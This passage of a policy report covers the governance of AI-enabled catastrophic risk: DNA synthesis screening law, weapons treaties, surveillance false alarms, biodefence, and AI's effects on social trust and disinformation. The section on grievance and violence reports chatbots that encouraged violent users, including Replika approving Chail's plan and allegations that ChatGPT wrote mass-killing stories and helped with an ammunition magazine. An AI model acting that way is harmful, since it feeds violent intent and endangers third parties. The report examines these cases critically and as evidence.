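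*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) calls for screening software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of only checking whether it resembles one on a list. An American intelligence research programme has been developing tools for this. Such predictions will sometimes be wrong, and a supplier that delays too many harmless orders will lose customers to one that doesn't. Dangerous sequences that don't resemble any on the list are more of a concern with skilled groups than with novices, who could rarely design a new toxin or test whether it worked.

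On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which must not run any job that approved software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

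It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it leaves out many of the people who most worry security planners. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part.

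A bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would close the main gap. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, with audits and realistic tests. A House bill on the same subject went to committee in August. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favour of legislation. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make DNA. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law, because careful suppliers currently compete with rivals that save money by skipping the checks.

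Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that needs approval from the European Parliament and member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

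The duty to report suspicious orders may matter as much as the duty to refuse them. Suppose three in four suppliers would recognise a dangerous order. If those suppliers only refused it, an attacker who tried five suppliers would have about a 76% chance of finding one that shipped it. If they also reported every refused order to the FBI, the attacker would have only a 25% chance of getting the DNA before being reported. This helps explain why *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for policies and public disclosures that leave attackers unsure which suppliers are careless. Its targets for 2030 are that over 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

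Good screening would seriously hinder a novice, who depends on suppliers. It would hinder a skilled group less, because some people can grow dangerous organisms without buying any DNA. It would barely affect a state.

Customer checks, like identity checks on AI users, do little to stop insiders such as Bruce Ivins, so laboratory controls matter more for them. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that in July 2026 the White House restricted research that could make pathogens more dangerous, as well as some research abroad. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues for better laboratory safety in general, because AI will probably lead more people, including well-meaning hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories, to attempt ambitious experiments. Better safety would prevent accidents, which are much more common than attacks, and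 make dangerous material harder to steal.

### What the treaties cover

Three international agreements ban these weapons or try to keep them from non-state actors:

| Agreement | Main purpose | Who checks | Duty concerning non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons | No inspectorate | States must prohibit such weapons on their territory |
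| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans chemical weapons, including their use | OPCW inspectors visit sites that states declare | States must make banned activities a crime |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Keeps nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors | A committee reviews states' own reports | States must pass and enforce laws, guard materials and control exports |

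The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Inspecting for biological weapons is difficult because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and a small sample is enough to restart production. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* adds that the convention predates today's AI and is poorly suited to the problems AI creates.

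The chemical convention is much stronger. Its members destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. But Syria kept chemical weapons it had not declared, and Russia has used chloropicrin in Ukraine. Members can demand a surprise inspection of almost any site in another member country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

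Finding a terrorist's workshop depends on national police forces and laws, because neither convention gives inspectors a way to do it. This is why the Security Council passed Resolution 1540 after A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was discovered. The resolution binds every member of the United Nations, including countries that have not joined the conventions. However, its committee cannot inspect anything or punish a government that passes a good law but never enforces it, so smugglers and terrorists can look for the country with the weakest controls.

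The treaties therefore do most to restrain states that care about their reputation or fear sanctions. They affect novices and small groups only indirectly, through measures such as DNA screening laws. A state that breaks a treaty can also put others at risk, because it trains people and produces materials that may later leave its control.

### Surveillance and its false alarms

Controls on materials would be useless in Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where anyone could make a bomb from a battery, some metal and a little glass. He argues that governments there would need "preventive policing" good enough to stop almost every attempt before it succeeded. His most extreme version is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious.

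Bostrom thinks this might be the only way to survive if a sufficiently destructive technology became that easy to use. He does not recommend building it now, but thinks governments could consider preparing the ability in advance. His reasoning is sound for the world he imagines, but the most dangerous weapons still require materials or skills that are hard to get, so governments have much less intrusive ways to stop most people.

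The main objection is that such a system would end private life for billions of people who have done nothing wrong. It would also give enormous power to whoever ran it. In the 1960s, the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. A government with recordings of everyone could do this to any opponent. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that total surveillance would not stop governments from enforcing laws selectively or criminalising harmless behaviour. If the system helped make a dictatorship permanent, that would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but weighs it against the possible destruction of civilisation.

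Even a benevolent and very accurate system would make mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people would try to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and that an AI system correctly flags 99% of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. The table compares screening everyone once, giving those flagged a second, independent check of the same accuracy, and screening only a hypothetical 200,000 customers of DNA suppliers, five of whom are attackers.

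| Search | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one check | 990 | 8 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Everyone, two independent checks | 980 | 8,000 | 1 in 9 |
| DNA customers, one check | 5 | 200 | 1 in 41 |

If an investigator needed one day to clear each person, the first search would occupy about 36,000 investigators for a year. Many of the 8 million would be virologists, crime novelists or teenagers with a morbid sense of humour. A second check would probably make similar mistakes, because whatever made the novelist look suspicious the first time would still be there. Any real system would probably be less accurate than this one, because there have been too few mass-casualty attackers to learn from.

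The search of DNA customers has a much better ratio because it starts with people who are already seeking something an attacker might want. It would still miss anyone who never orders DNA. The RAND team wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to combine warning signs that may look insignificant to each of them alone. For example, an AI company might ban a user who keeps asking how to make a virus more contagious, and a DNA supplier might refuse an order from the same person. Either event could be innocent, but together they warrant a police visit. This would also let companies share information about many legitimate scientists, so it would need strict limits on what they pass on and how long anyone keeps it.

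MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre judges threats rather than searching the population for suspects. Khanna reports that it brings together experts from several organisations and draws on all available intelligence, and that the intelligence agencies also work with the AI Security Institute. Its assessments could help investigators recognise and drop false alarms, but the centre is too new for outsiders to know how well it works.

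Surveillance is most promising against groups, because their members have to communicate, recruit and buy things. A careful person working alone gives the police fewer chances to detect a plot. Surveillance offers no protection against a government that controls it, and little against a foreign government that runs its weapons programme inside guarded laboratories.

### Detecting an outbreak and slowing it down

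Unlike the other measures, biodefence works no matter who started the outbreak. It also works against natural diseases, so a country benefits from it even if nobody ever attacks.

Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, authorities that notice an outbreak 20 days sooner will face 1/32 as many cases. Most countries detect a new disease when doctors see unusual cases and send samples for testing, by which time it may have spread for weeks. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, considers this too slow for diseases made with AI's help.

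One alternative is to test sewage and other samples continuously. Ordinary tests look for a particular virus, but metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody knew to look for. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, whose report comes from the same Harvard centre, propose a nationwide American system with legal deadlines for detecting threats. A multi-year trust fund would pay for it and release emergency money automatically, so that funding would not depend on politicians remembering the last epidemic.

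AI could help here by picking out a few suspicious sequences among billions of harmless ones. But it can't analyse samples that nobody has collected, and officials can't tell just from finding a strange sequence in a sewer whether it will make people ill. They would face a smaller version of the false-alarm problem, since closing a city over a harmless virus would make people less likely to believe the next warning.

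Once an outbreak has begun, cleaner indoor air can slow diseases that spread through it. Ventilation and filters remove infectious particles, and some kinds of ultraviolet light disable them. In one test in a room-sized chamber, lamps emitting far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, reduced the concentration of living airborne bacteria by more than 98%. Evidence from everyday settings is weaker. During a measles epidemic in 1941, far fewer pupils caught the disease in Philadelphia-area classrooms with ultraviolet lamps than in those without. Later trials in other schools found little benefit. One likely reason is that children also caught measles outside school, such as on the bus.

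Masks protect people in places that air cleaning doesn't reach. A well-fitting respirator filters out most airborne particles, and a reusable one can last for months. Governments need to buy respirators before an epidemic, because everyone will want them once it starts. In early 2020, the US national stockpile had about 12 million disposable respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion in a year. The people who supply food, water and electricity need protection most urgently, since many more could die if those services failed.

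These measures work much better together. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average, half of them in public buildings. Cleaner air that prevents 80% of the infections in those buildings would reduce the average from 3 to 1.8, and the epidemic would still grow. If masks then halved the remaining infections everywhere, the average would fall to 0.9 and the epidemic would shrink. But people would have to agree to wear the masks, which depends partly on public trust.

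### Vaccines and the balance between attack and defence

Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to reduce this to 100 days for future pandemics. But an unchecked outbreak that doubled every four days would double 25 times in 100 days, enough to turn 100 cases into more than 3 billion. Even with a vaccine that fast, countries would need masks, clean air and other measures to slow the disease first.

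AI can already speed up vaccine design, but designing a Covid-19 vaccine took only days. AI could save more time by helping scientists prepare before an outbreak. Many dangerous viruses belong to a few dozen families, and a vaccine against one virus can serve as a template for vaccines against its relatives. With AI, researchers could design candidates for each family and predict which ones are likely to work. They could then begin human trials of the best candidates years before anyone needed them.

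AI can't make a trial volunteer's immune system respond faster, and people still have to build factories and keep them ready. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a "warm start", with manufacturers and clinical trial sites prepared in advance. If these preparations cut the delay to 100 days, it would be mostly because of money and organisation, with useful help from AI.

Most specialists think the offence-defence balance in biology currently favours attackers. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by a RAND team, points out that a single pathogen that gets through could cause a global catastrophe, so defenders have to stop every one. The only clear advantage it finds for defenders is that they have more money and equipment and can work openly. That advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect AI to help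 attackers faster than defenders, because AI models improve much more quickly than anyone can build physical defences.

Their argument is persuasive for vaccines, which have to match the pathogen, but weaker for respirators and air filters, which trap particles whatever genes are inside them. A better biology model would give an attacker no obvious way around a good filter. But filters work only where people have installed them, and fitting out millions of buildings takes years. The balance could therefore shift towards defence, but not through AI progress alone. Governments would have to start building these defences before they knew whether an attack was coming.

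### Deterring states

Screening and policing are least able to stop states, but preparation can help deter them. A government that wants a biological weapon for military advantage has less reason to build one if its enemy can quickly contain the disease. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls this "deterrence by denial". She argues that it works only if other countries can see the defences, so governments should demonstrate them by responding fast to natural outbreaks anywhere. One example is CEPI's accelerated work on a vaccine for the Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

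Denial should deter a calculating general more than it would deter a cult that hopes to end the world, because the cult might release its germ anyway on the chance that the defences would fail. States have to worry that a contagious disease will reach their own people, so rivals share an interest in preventing such attacks. Guerra thinks the United States will need to coordinate its defences with other countries, particularly China, because controls that cover only half the world will not work.

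Threatening to punish a state requires knowing that it was responsible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to turn an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service. Such a service could help show that someone had altered a virus, but that alone would not identify who. A state could also use a natural strain or try to make the outbreak look like another country's accident. The anthrax letters of 2001 contained a well-studied microbe and arrived in envelopes that investigators could examine, yet the FBI took almost seven years to name Ivins publicly as the culprit.

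## How division and weapons danger feed each other, and what might protect trust

Masks, health warnings and police investigations work better when people trust each other and the authorities, so a loss of social cohesion could make an attack with a weapon of mass destruction more damaging. It could also make an attack more likely by giving more people a reason to kill. An attack, a false report of one, or heavy surveillance to prevent one could then divide people further. There is good evidence for parts of this cycle, but much less evidence that AI is speeding it up.

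### From grievance to violence

In his October 2026 speech, MI5 head Ken McCallum said the most marked trend of the past year was a rise in cases where extremist versions of anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievance were "tipping into terrorist intent". Anadolu reports that one MI5 investigation concerned a radicalised 13-year-old in Britain and helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack.

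MI5 sees plots that the public doesn't, so this is good evidence that division can motivate terrorism. It is weaker evidence about weapons of mass destruction, because someone who hates one group has little reason to start an epidemic that would also reach their own. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes nihilistic violent extremists, who seek destruction and notoriety without a coherent political cause. They are a closer match to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Loneliness may matter more in such cases than hostility between political groups.

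A chatbot might turn a grievance into a plan by agreeing with it. The best-documented case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told an AI companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it told him this would be all right.

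According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika, and the judge found that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became mentally ill. A psychiatrist for the prosecution thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. But it had also told Chail that his purpose was to live, and he later told police that remembering this made him give up.

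Later research suggests that such encouragement is not unique to Replika. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. All 19 had reported psychological harm from chatbots. In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in about 17% of these cases and encouraged the thoughts in about a third, although one passage of the paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17%. The study shows that chatbots can respond dangerously, but it does not show how often they do, because people who report harm are not typical users and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model.

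A new lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the Tumbler Ridge attacker, which would make their conversations more than the missed warning they first appeared to be. Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026) describes more than a year of conversations. According to Seal (2026), in *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'*, the husband of one victim alleges that ChatGPT wrote detailed stories of mass killing at the attacker's request and became "an encouraging co-conspirator". CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) adds an allegation that it helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity ammunition magazine. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

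The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism has counted over 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). The count does not show how many of these people would have attacked without AI. Allen considers radicalisation by chatbot exceedingly rare and thinks chatbots mostly worsen existing vulnerabilities. In late 2025, he knew of only two possible political cases, Chail and a French 17-year-old who claimed ChatGPT had partly radicalised him.

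*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), by Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, calls chatbot radicalisation "the most difficult problem" that generative AI creates for terrorism law. Extremists could build a chatbot to recruit people, but an ordinary chatbot could also accidentally encourage a lonely user towards extremism. Trust-and-safety workers interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) said both kinds already existed. Prosecutors need a human defendant, and there may not be one when a chatbot radicalises someone by accident.

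It is therefore well established that chatbots have encouraged some people who were already disturbed or violent. Some argue that chatbots also turn people who would otherwise have harmed nobody into attackers, but this has not yet been shown. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with researchers, which would help test this claim.

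### Distrust and epidemics

The evidence that distrust makes an epidemic worse comes mostly from Covid-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated infections in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, after adjusting for factors such as income, population density and the seasons. Countries with more trust had fewer infections. Official pandemic preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with infections.

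They also estimated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, assuming that trust caused the difference in infections. That level of trust in government might have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% range 5.7% to 17.8%), and that level of trust in other people might have reduced them by 40.3% (95% range 24.3% to 51.4%).

Those are large effects, but trusting countries differ from distrustful ones in many ways that the adjustments may have missed. Most of the variation in infections also remained unexplained. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found lower mortality where trust was higher. The pandemic could not have caused these differences in trust, because the surveys predate it. Inequality or some other long-standing condition could still have caused the differences in both trust and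 mortality.

Distrust might keep an epidemic going by leading fewer people to wear masks. In the earlier example, cleaner air cut the average number of people each patient infects to 1.8, and masks halved that to 0.9, so the epidemic shrank. If only seven in ten people wore masks and the benefit fell in proportion, the average would be about 1.2 and the epidemic would keep growing. About nine in ten people would have to wear them to stop it.

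Distrust might also delay the discovery of an outbreak. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found more complete Covid-19 records in countries where people trusted health workers, perhaps because people there were more willing to get tested. Trust in government made no difference.

Distrust is strongly associated with worse epidemics, and some of that association is probably causal. This does not show that AI would make the next epidemic worse. The association was strongest for trust in other people, which has stayed roughly level in American surveys since chatbots appeared.

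### False alarms and disputed blame

A false report of an attack can cause some of the harm of a real one. In September 2014, people in Louisiana received text messages about toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical plant, while fake accounts posted invented videos and news pages. The company and local officials denied the story within hours, and it had little effect. Journalists later traced the hoax to Russia's Internet Research Agency. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, briefly pushed down American share prices. The Louisiana hoax must have taken a team a lot of work, but one person could now produce similar material in an afternoon.

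False claims about who carried out an attack can be more dangerous. After a teenager killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, posts falsely described the attacker, who was born in Cardiff, as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The next day, rioters attacked a mosque in the town, and crowds elsewhere later tried to burn hotels housing asylum seekers. The rumour did not depend on AI. Correcting it was not enough to stop the riots, which continued for days after a judge allowed the attacker to be named.

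A false claim could also lead a government to retaliate. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Nothing followed, and no known hoax has started a war between nuclear powers. The danger is hypothetical but serious, because leaders in a crisis may have only minutes to judge whether a report is true.

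Doubt can also help a real attacker. After the 2018 nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, researchers at King's College London counted 138 different accounts of the case in two Russian state outlets over four weeks. The confusion did not stop more than 20 countries from expelling Russian diplomats. It might hinder a response more after an epidemic, when investigators may have no suspect and no physical evidence like the poisoned door handle in the Skripal case, only a virus that could have come from nature.

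### When surveillance costs trust

The best evidence on surveillance and trust comes from East Germany. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places on either side of district borders, where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited different numbers of informers. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted strangers less and were less likely to vote. This is strong evidence about a dictatorship in which a colleague or friend might be an informer, but it does not show that other surveillance, such as security cameras, has the same effect.

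Smaller programmes in democracies have also damaged trust. In 2010, police in Birmingham, England, used counterterrorism money to put up more than 200 cameras in mainly Muslim neighbourhoods, but presented them as a measure against ordinary crime. After residents protested, the police apologised and took the cameras down. Losing residents' trust can weaken security, because relatives and neighbours are often the first to notice that someone is planning violence.

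AI makes the choice harder, because software can read millions of private conversations. The Tumbler Ridge killings are a good argument for reporting more users to the police. But if chatbots might report users, someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them, and Moore and colleagues note that talking about such thoughts can help patients. A high threshold for reporting, and human review before anyone calls the police, would limit this harm. Nobody has published good evidence on how AI monitoring affects trust.

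### Labels and provenance records

Some remedies are meant to restore confidence in what people see. A label shows viewers that AI made an image, and a watermark hides a signal in the image for software to detect. A provenance record is a digitally signed history that the camera or editing program attaches to the file, so anyone can check where the file came from and whether someone has altered it.

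All of these safeguards fail easily. Someone running an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, and many platforms delete provenance records when people upload files. In 2025, The Washington Post posted to eight platforms an AI-generated video that carried a provenance record, and only one platform gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial.

Labels on AI-generated content also have side effects. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. An "AI-generated" label made people less likely to believe a headline whether it was true or false, because the label indicates how the headline was made, not whether it is accurate. Labels could even add to the general doubt they are meant to reduce.

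Provenance records look more useful for proving that real recordings are authentic. A broadcaster that filmed a minister taking a bribe could publish the signed original, which would make it harder for the minister to call it fake. The main risk is to privacy, since a record that identifies the camera's owner could endanger someone filming police violence, so people must be able to leave their names out. Mandatory labels raise a free speech problem. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds, after a challenge by a man who had made a parody of Kamala Harris.

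### Concealed accounts and the duties of platforms

A rule that AI accounts must identify themselves would give readers a better idea of how many people hold an opinion. The operator of a malicious swarm would ignore it, so platforms would still have to find the hidden accounts. They could look for coordinated activity or ask users to prove that they are human. Some proposed systems would let users do this without revealing their names, but they could exclude people without documents, and a badly designed one could expose dissidents. There is little evidence yet on whether either approach would protect trust.

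Platforms can also change what their software promotes. During the 2020 American election, researchers showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months, and found no detectable effect on polarisation. A more selective change worked better in a ten-day experiment in 2024 with about 1,250 users of X. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or democratic norms lower in some participants' feeds. Those participants then felt about two points warmer towards the other party, on a 100-point scale, than participants whose feeds stayed the same.

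That effect is small, but it is one of the few direct results on cohesion, and the researchers achieved it without deleting anything. Somebody still had to define hostility, and a government that chose the definition could use it to suppress criticism. Heavy fines may also lead platforms to remove lawful posts to be safe. When the EU introduced strict rules on political advertising in 2025, Google and Meta stopped carrying such advertisements there.

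### Action against foreign operators

Governments can sanction foreign operators, prosecute their local helpers and seize their websites. Most of these measures restrict speech less than rules on content do, because they depend on who secretly funds or controls an account. But the effects may not last. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, a study of about 775,000 tweets found that posts by users who had interacted with the outlets became less pro-Russian, but only for about two weeks. Other accounts seem to have filled the gap. The ban also prevented Europeans from choosing to read a hostile government's views, which is a real loss of freedom even if those views are mostly propaganda.

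### Education, correction and deliberation

Matt Freear's commentary for RUSI argues that exposing falsehoods is not enough and that people need to understand how AI influences them. Experiments suggest that lessons can help if they are long enough. Short tips on spotting false news helped Americans tell true headlines from false ones, but had no clear effect in rural India. A longer course did better in the Indian state of Bihar, where more than 13,000 teenagers took part in a trial of classes held over about 14 weeks. Those who attended were still better at judging news four months later, and their parents improved too.

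Education doesn't restrict anyone's speech, although a government could use it to teach children to trust only official sources. It is also slow. The Bihar trial measured how well students judged information, but not whether they trusted other people.

AI can help more directly. In experiments, chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Google DeepMind has also built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for small groups. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants had agreed to take part, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Such a mediator also collects people's political opinions, and whoever runs it could bias the statements.

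### What the law requires

| Remedy | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and provenance | AI Act requires marking of AI-generated media and disclosure of deepfakes from August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems | No general duty | No general federal duty; California requires large AI providers to mark media from August 2026 |
| Concealed AI accounts | AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system | No specific rule | No general federal rule; California bans undisclosed bots that try to influence a sale or vote |
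| Platform duties | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and security | Platforms must tackle illegal content, including foreign interference, but not most lawful falsehoods | No general duty; federal law mostly protects platforms from liability for users' posts |
| Foreign operators | Sanctions and bans on some state outlets | Foreign interference is a crime; some agents must register | Foreign agents must register; sanctions and prosecutions |
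| Media education | Member states must promote it | The regulator, Ofcom, must promote it | Required in some states' schools |
| AI correction and deliberation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The EU has begun to enforce its rules. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because the platform sold "verified" badges without properly checking who the buyers were.

Britain's law is less well suited to chatbots. Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* reports that Jonathan Hall, the terrorism law reviewer, called the Online Safety Act "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI" soon after it passed in 2023. In his 2025 report, Hall suggested that Parliament consider a new offence based on race hatred. The United States has moved away from this kind of regulation. In 2025, the Trump administration closed the FBI's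 task force on foreign influence and the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda.

### Is cohesion a security matter?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith says breakdowns in cohesion create the space in which extremism thrives. She praises McCallum for treating "societal resilience", which includes countering efforts to divide people, as part of national security, alongside protecting power stations and networks. Freear goes further, suggesting that a loss of trust could be as disruptive as the weapons scenarios that preoccupy governments. Sweden already has a Psychological Defence Agency to identify and counter foreign influence campaigns.

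The opposing worry is that once officials persuade the public that an issue threatens survival, they can justify secrecy and emergency powers that ordinary politics would not allow. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this "securitisation". If the issue is what citizens believe, officials will direct those powers at citizens' opinions. In 2023, the campaign group Big Brother Watch found that British government units set up to counter disinformation had also recorded criticism of pandemic policy by journalists, academics and members of Parliament.

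In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated online campaign for the winner. Supporters of the annulment saw it as a defence against manipulation. JD Vance, the American vice president, replied that a democracy was not very strong to begin with if foreign advertising could destroy it. The annulment may have stopped an unfair result, but it also gave millions of voters a reason to believe that officials would cancel an election if they disliked the result.

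The censorship argument can also serve political ends. In December 2025, the United States denied entry to a former European commissioner and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation, accusing them of suppressing American speech. Punishing people for their advocacy is hard to reconcile with defending free expression.

Governments could avoid much of the conflict by acting against covert conduct, such as hidden foreign payments and networks of fake people, and leaving sincere opinions alone. This would not settle every case. After the Southport murders, police arrested a woman over a post that repeated a false name for the attacker, then dropped the case for lack of evidence. The rumour helped to start a riot, but a rule against concealment would not have applied to her because she used her own account.

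The epidemic studies support government investment in social cohesion, but only weakly support policing opinion. Trust in other people was the kind of trust most closely associated with fewer infections, and there is little evidence that removing posts increases that trust.
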